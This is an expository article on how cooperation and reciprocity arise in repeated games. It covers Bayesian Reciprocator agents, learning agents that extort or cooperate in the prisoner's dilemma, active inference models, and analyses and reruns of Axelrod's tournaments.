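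Suppose Rose is a Reciprocator who can either give up 1 so that Bill gets 3, or keep it. If B is the probability she assigns to Bill being a Reciprocator too, giving changes her utility by 3B − 1, so she gives when B is above 1/3. This is the same c/b threshold as for reactive opponents, but applied to a belief. A Reciprocator considers only the payoffs of the current game, not how the opponent will respond, so Rose would still give in a round she knew was the last.

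In the simplest version, a player can also be Selfish, valuing only its own payoff, or Altruistic, valuing everyone's payoff equally. A Reciprocator initially assigns a 50% probability to another player being a Reciprocator and 25% to each of the other two types. Because 50% is above 1/3, Rose gives to a stranger.

After each action, the agent updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in each type by the chance that a player of that type would have acted this way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. To allow for execution errors, it sets that chance at 1 − ε for the action the type would choose and ε/n for every other action, where ε is the error rate and n is the number of available actions. With two actions and the 2.5% error rate used in the main simulations, the chances are 0.975 and 0.0125. Because neither chance is zero, the agent never rules out a type completely,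 and later evidence can raise its belief in that type again.

### One refusal, two conclusions

Suppose Rose moves first and gives, and Bill then keeps. A Selfish player would have kept, and an Altruistic one would have given. A Reciprocator would also have given, because Rose's gift would have raised his belief that she was a Reciprocator. Rose multiplies her starting belief in each type by the chance that a player of that type would keep, which gives 0.5 × 0.0125 = 0.00625 for Reciprocator, 0.25 × 0.0125 = 0.003125 for Altruistic and 0.25 × 0.975 = 0.24375 for Selfish. These sum to about 0.253, so her belief that Bill is a Reciprocator falls from 50% to 0.00625/0.253, or about 2.5%.

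Suppose Rose keeps and Bill keeps too. By the same arithmetic, a Reciprocator in Bill's place would be only 2.5% sure that Rose was one, so he would keep. The first product becomes 0.5 × 0.975 = 0.4875, the total rises to about 0.734, and Rose's belief that Bill is a Reciprocator rises to 66.4%.

| Bill's type | Rose's belief before | Belief if he keeps after she gave | Belief if he keeps after she kept |
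|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 50% | 2.5% | 66.4% |
| Altruistic | 25% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Selfish | 25% | 96.3% | 33.2% |

Gifts are ambiguous in the same way. If Bill gives after Rose gave, she becomes 66.4% sure that he is a Reciprocator. If he gives after she kept, she becomes 96.3% sure that he is Altruistic, and she will keep next time. So after one exchange, Rose gives exactly when she and Bill have just done the same thing, as a win-stay-lose-shift player would. After longer exchanges, her choices can differ from that player's because a Reciprocator's beliefs depend on everything it has seen.

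These beliefs also let two Reciprocators repair a mistake. Suppose Rose meant to give but kept by accident, and Bill kept in response. Rose is now 66.4% sure that Bill is a Reciprocator, so she gives. Her gift cancels the effect of her earlier keeping on Bill's belief about her, which returns to 50%, and he gives too. Rose has accepted one round of retaliation, as a contrite tit-for-tat player would, without separately tracking each player's standing.

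### Beliefs about beliefs

To interpret Bill's second refusal, Rose had to work out what he would have believed about her. An agent that skipped this step would treat both refusals alike and mistake retaliation for selfishness.

Bill's belief about Rose depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on without end. Researchers often cut this chain off after a few levels, ending with a model of a player who does not learn. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that such approximations make beliefs unstable and require a lot of computation. With ten players, each player models nine others, who each model nine more, so the third level alone contains 729 models.

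Rose estimates what Bill believes about her by working out what an outsider would conclude from only the events that she and Bill both witnessed. Bill can do the same calculation, so neither needs to model further levels of beliefs about beliefs. The outsider does not know that Rose is a Reciprocator or that she kept by accident, so Rose does not assume that Bill knows these things.

If every interaction is private, or if everyone sees every interaction, the number of beliefs an agent must store grows only in proportion to the number of players. When different groups see different events, the agent needs a separate set of beliefs for each group of witnesses. In the worst case, that means 2ᴺ sets for N players, or 1,024 for ten.

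The shortcut also assumes that players who witnessed the same event agree about what happened. *The Morality Game* (2026), which describes an online platform for cooperation experiments, outlines artificial agents that could represent a disagreement. These agents store explicit values for how much each player cares about the others and for each player's beliefs about how much the others care. In one example, a player believes that another values them at 0.8 when the true figure is −0.8.

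More levels of reasoning do not necessarily produce more cooperation. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, compared agents with different numbers of levels in an evolutionary model and found that cooperation favoured agents with fewer levels. In a summary included in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Tom Lenaerts and colleagues describe simulations in which reasoning about others did spread. Two players took turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ended the game, or double the pot and pass the choice to the other. Some agents took the pot at a preset step, while others assumed that their opponent reasoned one level less than they did and chose the best reply. The reasoners prevailed provided that their reasoning was imperfect and larger future gains were uncertain. They also evolved overoptimistic beliefs, which their further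 reasoning appeared to offset.

### Games that never repeat

An agent that judges motives does not need the same actions to be available in every round. To test this, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a *Game Generator* that draws a new game each time:

1. It picks two or three players, one of whom makes the decision.
2. It draws the number of kinds of gift at random, with an average of two.
3. For each kind it draws a cost c, which averages 1 and is sometimes zero, and an extra benefit b, which averages 5. The decision-maker can pay c to give any one of the other players c + b.
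4. It adds the option of doing nothing.

In one game, a player might choose whether to give up 1 so that another player gets 3. In another, the player might give 4 to either of two others without losing anything, and the choice shows whom the player favours. The actions appear in random order without labels, so a tit-for-tat player would have no previous action to copy.

This variety also helps distinguish Reciprocators from altruists. When Rose and Bill repeat the game of paying 1 to give 3, Bill would keep giving whether he was a Reciprocator or an altruist, so Rose's belief that he is a Reciprocator stays at about 66% however long they cooperate. If Bill could instead pay 2 to give Rose 2.5, an altruist would do so, but a Reciprocator who was 66% sure that Rose was also one would not, because he would value her gain at only about 1.7. In the simulations, Reciprocators often identified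 selfish players within a few interactions but took longer to recognise altruists. Once a Reciprocator recognises an altruist, it stops caring about the altruist's payoff, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator".

The three types then competed in populations of ten. At each step, a randomly chosen player usually copied another player's type, favouring players with high payoffs, and occasionally switched to a random type. The table shows when Reciprocators became the most common type.

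| Setting | What varied | Where Reciprocators did best |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair plays repeatedly in private | Number of games per pair | Three or more |
| Each pair plays nine games in private | Rate of execution errors | Below 30% |
| Players never meet twice | Share of actions that everyone sees | High shares |
| Players never meet twice, and everyone sees every action | Rate of observation errors | Below about 7.5% |

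Selfish players did best in very short games, probably because they could collect gifts from Reciprocators before being found out. Execution errors slowed learning, so the higher the error rate, the longer games had to be for Reciprocators to do well. Average payoffs were high wherever Reciprocators were common, so they were cooperating and not just outlasting their rivals. Reciprocators also outcompeted players who tried to keep their total payoffs equal to their partners'.

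In the games where players never met twice, they could not repay each other directly, so cooperation depended on *indirect reciprocity*, in which players help those who have helped others. The Reciprocator could do this without changes because it learns as easily from watching others' games as from playing its own. Observers also recognised altruists sooner, because they saw altruists give to players already known to be selfish.

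Cooperation in these one-off games survived execution error rates above 20% when enough actions were public, but not an observation error rate of 7.5%. Observation errors, like the classification errors that defeat contrite tit-for-tat, leave players with different records of the same event.

### The contest with fixed rules

The researchers had to return to the prisoner's dilemma to compare the Reciprocator with tit-for-tat. They tested the Reciprocator against unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, Forgiver and an extortion strategy with χ = 2. They used populations of 100 and varied the error rate, game length and benefit-to-cost ratio.

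Without the Reciprocator, cooperation prevailed only in long games with few errors and a high benefit-to-cost ratio. In those games, win-stay-lose-shift was the most common strategy when players moved simultaneously, and Forgiver was the most common when they took turns. Under other conditions, unconditional defectors took over. When the researchers added the Reciprocator, it became the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions they tried, in both versions of the game. The cooperative fixed rules broke down when the error rate exceeded 10%, while the Reciprocator still did best at error rates of 20% to 30%.

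A Reciprocator forgives more as it learns more about its partner. If Rose gives and Bill then keeps on his first move, her belief that he shares her motives falls from 50% to 2.5%. If he has already given twice, the same refusal leaves that belief at about 66%, because his earlier gifts make an accident the more likely explanation. A generous tit-for-tat player would forgive with the same probability in both cases.

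The comparison favoured the Reciprocator because its starting beliefs included a model of every rival it might meet in the tournament, which the fixed rules lacked. Generous tit-for-tat was also handicapped by forgiving 66% of defections. That rate suits very long games with b = 3 and c = 1, but the safe maximum is about 63% in games that last ten rounds on average. This handicap cannot explain the whole result, because the Reciprocator was also the most common strategy in cooperating populations when it competed with every deterministic rule based on the last round.

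The Reciprocator could still lose good partners because it cares only about its own type. If it became certain that an opponent was playing tit-for-tat, it would give that opponent's payoff no weight and defect, since it does not look ahead to the retaliation. Both players would then earn less than if they had kept cooperating.

Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, also pit players who learn by Bayesian inference against reactive ones. A Bayesian form of tit-for-tat promoted cooperation in their model.

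### Motives that are not on the list

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that the Reciprocator's behaviour is a signal that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it", and that a few defections would expose a cheat who only looked like a cooperator. A perfect mimic would indeed have to make every gift that a Reciprocator would make, but an imperfect mimic can do better by withholding some of them.

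Suppose Rose and Bill play the game with a cost of 1 and a gift of 3 in every round. Rose moves first, and Bill gives in odd rounds and keeps in even ones. Each refusal cancels one gift in Rose's calculation, so her belief that he is a Reciprocator alternates between 66% and 50%. It never falls below 1/3, so she gives every time. Bill averages 2.5 per round and Rose 0.5, whereas each would average 2 if he always gave.

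For Bill to be a Reciprocator, half his actions would have to be mistakes, which is implausible with an error rate of 2.5%. But Rose considers only three types, and neither of the others explains his actions better. If she added a type that gives every other time, she would soon detect his pattern.

Bill could also exploit differences in stakes. If a Reciprocator would have paid in both cases, the update treats refusing to pay 5 and refusing to pay 1 as equally strong evidence. Bill could therefore build trust by giving when he would lose little, and keep whenever he would lose a lot.

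People seem to judge motives by degree rather than by type. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) asked 83 people to watch four computer players choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and someone else, and then predict their later choices. The researchers compared a model of these predictions that treats self-interest and altruism as continuous scales with over 15,000 models that sort players into a few fixed types. On a measure of error where random guessing scored about 13,270, the continuous model scored 5,811 and the best fixed-type model about 8,470. The continuous model also gives more weight to choices with more at stake, which would make Bill's trick with cheap gifts less effective. Stanley and colleagues caution that simpler categories might work better when people have less evidence.

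In a second experiment, 73 people chose payoffs for themselves and each other. Most gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own. Someone with those weights would not give up 1 point to give someone else 3, since they would value the gift at only a third of a point. A Reciprocator that considers three types would therefore classify them as Selfish, even though they care a little about other people's payoffs.

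If motives were on a continuous scale, two players would almost never have exactly the same ones, so the probability in the Reciprocator's utility function would always be close to zero. The agent would instead have to measure how similar another player's motives were to its own, and its designer would have to decide how much similarity was enough.

The agent could also write its own list. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method in which a language model writes short programs that could explain what an agent has done so far. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, allowing for errors much as the Reciprocator does. In a grid world and a simulated household, it predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than rival methods, and in the grid world it predicted people's actions about as well as other people could. Jha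 and colleagues also argue that methods based on inferring goals and beliefs, in which they include the Reciprocator, require too much computation as the number of agents grows.

A method like this might catch Bill, because "give in odd rounds" is a very short program. But it predicts behaviour without identifying motives, and a Reciprocator would need to know why someone was following a program such as "give if the other player gave".

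## Whether learning agents come to reciprocate

The Bayesian Reciprocator reciprocates because its designers wrote reciprocity into its utility function. A learner that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own payoff has to discover reciprocity for itself, and two such learners usually end up defecting against each other.

To see why, suppose two players with reactive strategies play very long donation games. After each game, both change their p and q slightly in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest (the payoff *gradient*). Cooperating raises a player's payoff only if the opponent's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, so each player raises p and q if its opponent is above that threshold and lowers them if its opponent is below it.

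When cooperating gives the other player twice what the cooperator gives up, the threshold is 1/2. If p and q start as random numbers between 0 and 1, p exceeds q by more than 1/2 only one time in eight. Most players therefore have no reason to cooperate, so they lower their p and q. Their degree of reciprocity eventually falls towards zero, and then their opponents have no reason to cooperate either.

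Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 such pairs, adding a little random noise to each adjustment. After 1,240 steps, 98.9% of the pairs cooperated in fewer than 5% of rounds, while the other 1.1% cooperated nearly all the time. Both players start above the threshold in about one pair in 64, or 1.6%, so pairs seem to learn to cooperate only when both players happen to start there.

Each of these learners ignores the fact that its opponent is also learning, and that defecting now may teach the opponent to defect later.

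### Learners that shape other learners

Some of the researchers who later described embedded agents tried to correct this. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of agent. A *naive learner* plays a batch of games, adjusts its strategy to earn more, and repeats. A *learning-aware* agent adjusts its strategy only after a whole series of these batches, aiming to increase its total payoff over the series. That total includes what it earns after the naive learner has changed, so the agent benefits from teaching the naive learner to cooperate.

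The agents learned extortion, in which one player makes an adapting opponent cooperate while taking the larger share of the gains. They played a donation game in which cooperating costs a player 1 (c) and gives the other player 2 (b). One extortion strategy is to cooperate with probability 5/7 after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects. Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 and gets back an average of 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43, so a naive learner will learn to cooperate every time. It then earns 0.43 per round, while the extorter earns 1.29, three times as much. The agents' strategies could also depend on their own last action, but most came close to known extortion strategies, even when they started from defection.

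Two players who use the 5/7 strategy against each other soon stop cooperating, as extorters do. But because each faces an opponent whose degree of reciprocity, 5/7, is above the threshold of 1/2, each would gain by cooperating more, for example by sometimes forgiving a defection. In the experiments, extorters that kept learning against each other did become cooperative.

Meulemans and colleagues then trained agents against a mixture of naive and learning-aware opponents. The naive opponents gave the agents a reason to move from defection to extortion, and the learning-aware ones gave them a reason to move on to cooperation. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection, because no agent could watch another learn and so discover that its own behaviour made a difference.

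Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed groups. A defector can gain by sometimes cooperating after a round in which only its opponent cooperated, because this teaches naive learners to cooperate more. Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either. Agents that started with tit-for-tat moved to strategies that taught naive learners faster, but still cooperated fully with each other.

These results came from exact calculations, which are possible only in simple games. For agents with neural networks, the researchers also had to account for the fact that a naive learner averages over a batch of games (16 in the prisoner's dilemma experiments), so one action in one game has little effect on what it learns. Their training method, COALA-PG, credits each action with the later payoffs from all the games in the batch and adds up these small effects. Agents trained this way extorted naive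 learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. Agents trained with two rival methods that gave too much weight to the current game ended up defecting. In a two-player version of Cleanup, agents trained with COALA-PG got naive players to do more of the cleaning, and divided the work more evenly among themselves.

The same account explains an older method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent simulates its opponent taking selfish learning steps from the opponent's current strategy, then changes its own strategy in the way that would bring it the most reward after those steps. Two LOLA agents cooperate when they simulate only a few steps. When they simulate 20, the simulated opponent differs too much from the real one, so each agent learns to extort the simulated opponent and both get little reward.

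### Adapting within a single game

These methods either need a model of how the opponent learns or divide agents into fast and slow learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. Its agents adapt to an opponent during a game without any change to their networks, and this adaptation replaces the naive learner's updates.

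Each agent is a *sequence model*, a network that takes in the whole history of a game and predicts what comes next. It plays games of 100 rounds with the same payoffs as before (2, 1, 0 and −1). Its opponent is another learning agent in half of the games and a fixed policy in the other half. The fixed policy consists of five random numbers, which are the chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it has, so it must infer this from the opponent's moves.

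The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard reinforcement learning method. The network learns to predict its future payoff, and actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely.

The second is new, and the researchers call it *predictive policy improvement*. A single network learns to predict the whole stream of the agent's own actions, its observations (which show both players' last moves) and its rewards. It starts by learning from 200,000 games between random fixed policies. Training then runs in 30 phases:

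1. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after cooperating and after defecting.
2. It multiplies the network's predicted probability of each action by exp(βQ), where Q is the average payoff in the simulations, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. After 20,000 games played this way, the researchers reset the network and retrain it on all the games so far.

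With β set to 0.01, an expected advantage of 10 points raises an action's odds by only about 10%. The gains build up because the retrained network learns to predict the agent's improved play, and the next phase starts from that play.

Agents trained with either algorithm came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection, however, if the researchers removed the fixed policies, so that agents met only other learners. The same happened if the researchers kept the fixed policies but told each agent at the start which policy it was facing, or that it was facing a learner. An agent with this information has no need to adapt during the game, so its opponent has no adaptation to exploit, and the two learners return to defecting.

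To show how adaptation leads to cooperation, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process one step at a time.

They first trained an agent against fixed policies only. It learned to identify an unfamiliar policy within a game and switch to the best response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation look like the best response. With predictive policy improvement, the extorter earned about 0.9 points per round, slightly less than the 1 point from mutual cooperation but more than its victim. With A2C, it earned about 1.25, perhaps by exploiting quirks of the frozen network.

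Finally, two extorters learned against each other. Each agent's attempt at extortion made the other more cooperative during a game, and training then reinforced the change. Pairs trained with predictive policy improvement settled on cooperation. Pairs trained with A2C moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the random starting point.

The full mixture appears to work the same way. Partway through training, agents tried to extort their opponent early in each game, and learners responded by cooperating more. Random fixed policies keep this process going because an agent that stopped adapting would do badly in half its games.

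The central idea, that agents end up cooperating when each tries to extort the other, comes from the earlier work on learning-aware agents. The new design still needs a varied set of opponents, but it does not need a separate class of naive learners, a long series of games that spans their updates, or any assumption about how an opponent learns.

Weis and colleagues also define a *predictive equilibrium*, in which all the agents act on their networks' predictions and each network predicts the resulting games as well as it can. They prove that one version of this equilibrium always exists if agents can choose among networks at random, and that another always exists if the only requirement is that small changes to a network don't appear to improve it. Neither proof shows that the agents will cooperate, so the evidence for cooperation comes from the experiments. These used small networks and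 only the prisoner's dilemma, though the researchers expect the approach to extend to language models, which also adapt to their context.

### Populations in which some learn faster than others

Wolfe and Plotkin found that selfish learners can learn to cooperate even if they don't anticipate anyone's learning and don't adapt during a game. They simulated 2,500 players with reactive strategies in the donation game with b = 1 and c = 1/2. The players' p and q started at random values and stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, which has the same effect as a small rate of execution errors. At each step, every player played everyone and then followed its payoff gradient, and its *learning rate* determined how far it moved.

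When all players had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended at unconditional defection. When the rates varied evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it approached generous tit-for-tat. The two populations went through similar stages before they parted:

| Stage | Equal learning rates | Varied learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness collapses | q falls to its minimum, and p falls too | q falls to its minimum, but some slow learners keep a high p |
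| Nobody forgives | p keeps falling | Players with a high p draw others towards them |
| The populations part | Everyone defects unconditionally | p rises to its maximum and q rises towards 0.5 |
| Long run | Defection continues | The population slowly settles at generous tit-for-tat |

The slow learners make the difference because they still have much of their original p by the time nearly everyone defects. At first, every player gains by lowering both p and q, and the fast learners soon become defectors. Once nearly everyone defects, a player rarely has any cooperation to return, so its p hardly affects its payoff. Against a population of unconditional defectors, the gradient lowers q 999 times as fast as p. The slow learners therefore stop forgiving defection while still returning cooperation, and end up close to tit-for-tat.

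When forgiveness ran out, the population with equal rates had a higher average p than the varied population, but its highest values of p were lower. The outcome was largely settled by then. The varied population still reached generous tit-for-tat when the researchers gave it equal, sufficiently low rates from that point on, and the equal population still ended in defection when they gave it varied rates.

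They also proved conditions for each outcome when nobody forgives. Let s be an opponent's degree of reciprocity. If the average of (bs − c)(1 + s) over the population is positive, an unconditional defector gains by cooperating more. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, a tit-for-tat player adds about 1 to the sum and an unconditional defector subtracts 1/2. In a population with only these two types, the average is therefore positive only if more than a third play tit-for-tat. If the average is positive and q stays at its minimum, every player reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps, whatever its learning rate.

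In the full model, q does not stay at its minimum, because players start to forgive once their opponents reciprocate strongly enough. The condition for defection has no such restriction, but it is very strict because it gives each opponent above the threshold the greatest weight that opponent could have for any player. One nearly perfect tit-for-tat player among 2,500 is enough to violate it. Neither simulated population met either condition when forgiveness ran out. The one with equal rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900, and the other began to forgive before it met the condition for tit-for-tat. So the theorems explain which way a population tends to move, but they could not have been used to predict these two outcomes.

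Another theorem concerns populations in which every player has the maximum p. The only such population in which no player gains by changing q is one where everyone plays generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.499. Each player is then an equalizer, with a degree of reciprocity of exactly c/b. Two such players earn almost as much as two unconditional cooperators.

This state is easy to disturb. If everyone becomes slightly more forgiving, their degree of reciprocity drops below c/b and they all gain by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population with equal learning rates can't recover from such a change if the rate is low enough (up to 0.25 in this game). They also disturbed random players in 500 populations with equal rates and 500 with varied rates. Only the populations with varied rates returned to full reciprocity, and all of them did, again because slow learners kept a high p.

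A wider spread of learning rates allowed cooperation at lower benefit-to-cost ratios, but below a certain ratio, no spread was enough. Under the same conditions, populations of 1,000 agents nearly always reached the same outcome, while the outcome in populations of ten often differed from run to run.

Adding random noise to each adjustment, instead of varying the learning rates, also brought populations close to generous tit-for-tat. Nearly all isolated pairs still defected with noise, so a large population seems to matter at least as much as the source of the variety.

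### Learning what follows from each outcome

*An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) studies pairs of agents that learn to predict the game. *Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions whose predicted outcomes best match its preferences. For each possible joint outcome of the last round (CC, CD, DC or DD) and each action it might take next, each agent estimates the chance that its opponent will cooperate. The estimates all start at 50%, and the agent looks only one round ahead.

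With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the agents in effect score each action by adding its expected payoff to the uncertainty of its predicted outcome. At the start, defecting scores 3.69 and cooperating 2.69, so two identical agents both defect. As they keep defecting, each lowers its estimate of the probability that the other will cooperate after mutual defection. When that estimate falls to about 14%, the score for defecting drops below 2.69, and both switch to cooperating in the same round.

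They would not have switched if they had considered payoffs alone. At an estimate of 14%, defecting still has an expected payoff of 2.28, compared with 2 for cooperating. They cooperate only because the outcome of cooperating is less certain, so they are not purely self-interested in the way the gradient learners are.

After mutual cooperation, both agents at first defect, because they have not yet learned that this leads back to mutual defection. They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until they learn this, and then cooperate permanently. A higher learning rate makes this happen sooner. Because identical agents always act alike, each learns from experience that the other will do whatever it does, which Sasidevan and Sinha's co-action players assume.

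To see what rule the agents had learned, Demekas and colleagues stopped the learning and had one agent play against a random opponent. It played win-stay-lose-shift, cooperating after rounds in which the two had acted alike and defecting otherwise. Only the cooperating half of this rule came from experience. The agent had never seen a round in which the players acted differently, so its estimates for those rounds were still 50%, and at 50% defecting scores higher. The rule also does not deter defection with these payoffs, for the same reason that it does not with the standard ones.

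Pairs with different learning rates often fail to cooperate. The faster learner tries cooperation first, while the slower one is still defecting. The faster one learns that cooperating after mutual defection goes badly, and the slower one learns that defecting goes well. They reach lasting cooperation only if both happen to try it in the same round, which is generally more likely when their rates are close. Choosing actions with some randomness helps more pairs reach mutual cooperation by chance.

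Differences in learning rate therefore help Wolfe and Plotkin's populations but hurt these pairs. Slow learners in a large population preserve a strategy that others can later adopt, whereas the two agents in a pair have to change together and have no other agents to learn from.

### What each learner represents about the other

Cooperation between two trained agents is not enough evidence that they reciprocate, because it does not show how either would respond to a defection.

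| Study | What the learner represents about its opponent | Evidence that it reciprocates |
|---|---|---|
| Meulemans and colleagues, exact calculations | How naive opponents change as they learn | Strategies learned against naive opponents resemble extortion |
| Weis and colleagues | The opponent's likely behaviour, worked out from the whole game so far | Agents adapt to fixed policies, but pairs of learners show only high cooperation |
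| Wolfe and Plotkin | Nothing beyond the direction in which its own payoff rises | p is close to 1 and q close to 0.5 |
| Demekas and colleagues | The chance of cooperation after each joint outcome | Identical pairs play win-stay-lose-shift, and some other agents learn forms of tit-for-tat |

Wolfe and Plotkin's populations are the clearest case of players conditioning on an opponent's moves as tit-for-tat does, since p and q directly measure how players respond to cooperation and defection. But these players could choose only reactive strategies, so the form of the rule was built in and they had to learn only p and q.

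Weis and colleagues' agents could have used any rule based on the history of the game, which makes their cooperation more surprising and harder to interpret. Partway through training, they mostly defected against fixed policies that did not behave like tit-for-tat. This shows that they distinguished between opponents, but not that they would defect in response to a single defection by a cooperative partner. A direct test would be to force one defection in a game between two trained agents and watch the next few rounds.

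None of these learners had to discover the categories it used to compare its actions with its opponent's. The programmers labelled every move as cooperation or defection. Weis and colleagues' agents and the active inference agents also received each outcome with their own action first, so they didn't have to swap the roles themselves. None of the learners predicted an opponent's move by working out what they would do in its place. Predictive policy improvement comes closest, because it uses one network to predict both the agent's own moves and its opponent's, but the network has separate outputs for the two and nothing requires them to agree.

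## Performance in tournaments against fixed programs

Two agents that learned together may cooperate with each other but do badly against unfamiliar opponents. To compare strategies more widely, researchers hold tournaments in which each program plays repeated games against many others. The programs are fixed, so they respond to what happens during a match but carry nothing over to the next one.

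### A tournament with four players

In a *round-robin* tournament, every program plays every other, and the one with the highest total score wins. The organiser's most important choice is which programs to include. The organiser also decides how long matches last, whether each program plays a copy of itself, and whether to add noise by flipping a small share of moves. If chance affects play, the organiser has to repeat the tournament many times to separate skill from luck.

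Suppose each of four players plays ten-round matches against the others and against a copy of itself, with the standard payoffs. The fourth player uses tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Each row gives the scores of the player named on the left.

| | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-two-tats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 | 30 | 99 |
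| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 | 18 | 92 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 30 | 30 | 8 | 30 | 98 |

Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it wins the tournament because it never falls more than 5 points behind and earns 30 points against each cooperative program. The unconditional defector outscores each of the other three programs, but two of them retaliate, and it earns only 14 and 18 points from those matches.

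Small changes to the tournament produce a different winner:

| Change | Winner | Winner's total | Tit-for-tat's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches last six rounds | Always defect | 60 | 59 |
| Nobody plays a copy of itself | Always defect | 82 | 69 |
| A second unconditional cooperator joins | Always defect | 142 | 129 |
| A player joins who defects first and then copies | Tit-for-two-tats | 125 | 124 |

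The new players in the last two rows score only 120 and 109, but each changes which program wins. Axelrod called such programs "kingmakers".

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod's first tournament had 14 entries from researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma, plus a program that moved at random. Matches lasted 200 rounds, so two programs that cooperated every round would score 600 each. Tit-for-tat came first with an average of 504 per match, and the runner-up averaged 500.

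The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for never defecting first, and they earned about 600 from one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other programs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) attributes that order largely to two kingmakers, listed in the score table as Downing and Graaskamp. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of them, and none of the other seven nice programs came close to that score against both. When the researchers counted only the matches among the eight nice programs, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

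They also tried a format with three groups of five programs and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%.

Rapoport and colleagues point out that most sports rank players by matches won, and by that measure tit-for-tat came last, with no wins. The program with the most match wins had come eleventh on points. Points are the better measure for an agent that cares about its own payoff, because counting match wins rewards a program for keeping its opponent's score low, even when doing so lowers its own. The objection to the single round-robin format is harder to answer, because there is no obvious reason to prefer that format to groups and a final.

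Axelrod published an analysis of these results and invited entries for a second tournament, which had 63 programs. This time the entrants did not know how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again.

### Running the second tournament again

Axelrod ran the second tournament only once. Knight and colleagues recovered the entries' Fortran code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Each pair of programs played five matches per run, as in the original. Axelrod had drawn the five match lengths at random in advance, but his report lists only four: 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds. The report gives the average as 151, so the missing length must be 156.

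Tit-for-tat had the highest average score, 2.878 points per round, and won about 63% of the runs. The runner-up, k42r, averaged 2.861 and won about 31%. Tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's tournament was therefore likely but far from certain.

Otto Borufsen wrote k42r, which came third in the original tournament. It normally plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of mutual defection and the pattern in which two players take turns defecting. Every 25 rounds it checks how often its opponent has cooperated and switches to constant defection if the opponent seems to be moving at random or defecting most of the time.

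Most of the other programs finished within three places of their original rank. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's entry, which fell from second to twelfth. After its first 25 moves, this program retaliates only if the opponent has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and even then not always. A bug in the surviving code can keep the count of the opponent's cooperative moves from resetting between matches. A leftover count would make a new opponent look more cooperative than it was, so the program would retaliate less. Knight and colleagues fixed the bug for their runs but could not establish whether it had affected Axelrod's results.

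The mix of programs suited tit-for-tat. They cooperated in 75% of moves on average, and most that cooperated less than half the time finished near the bottom. Entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many designed programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

Axelrod had also found that a program's scores against five of the entries predicted its overall score. These five scores accounted for about 98% of the variation in overall scores in the original data and about 96% in the new runs. A designer could therefore have tested a new program against those five instead of the whole field, but the prediction holds only for this field.

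### New opponents and noise

To see how much the result depended on which programs entered, Knight and colleagues added programs from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library with 209 strategies that were not in the original tournament. They tried every combination of one to four of these strategies.

| Newcomers | Number of fields | Tit-for-tat wins | k42r wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
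| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | about 1.5 million | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | about 77 million | 75.4% | 21.7% |

These percentages are calculated across different fields, while the earlier 63% comes from repeated runs of one field, so a single newcomer did not necessarily make tit-for-tat stronger. The researchers do not explain why its share rises again with four newcomers. None of the 209 newcomers won when it joined alone, and even with four newcomers, one of the original programs won 98% of the time.

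Larger changes to the tournament did unseat tit-for-tat:

| Tournament | Winner | Tit-for-tat's place | k42r's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 original programs | Tit-for-tat | 1st | 2nd |
| The same, with 1% of moves flipped | Another original entry | Below 10th | 10th |
| Original programs plus Stewart and Plotkin's | ZD-GTFT-2 | 4th | 2nd |
| Original programs plus the whole library (272) | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | Below 16th | 16th |

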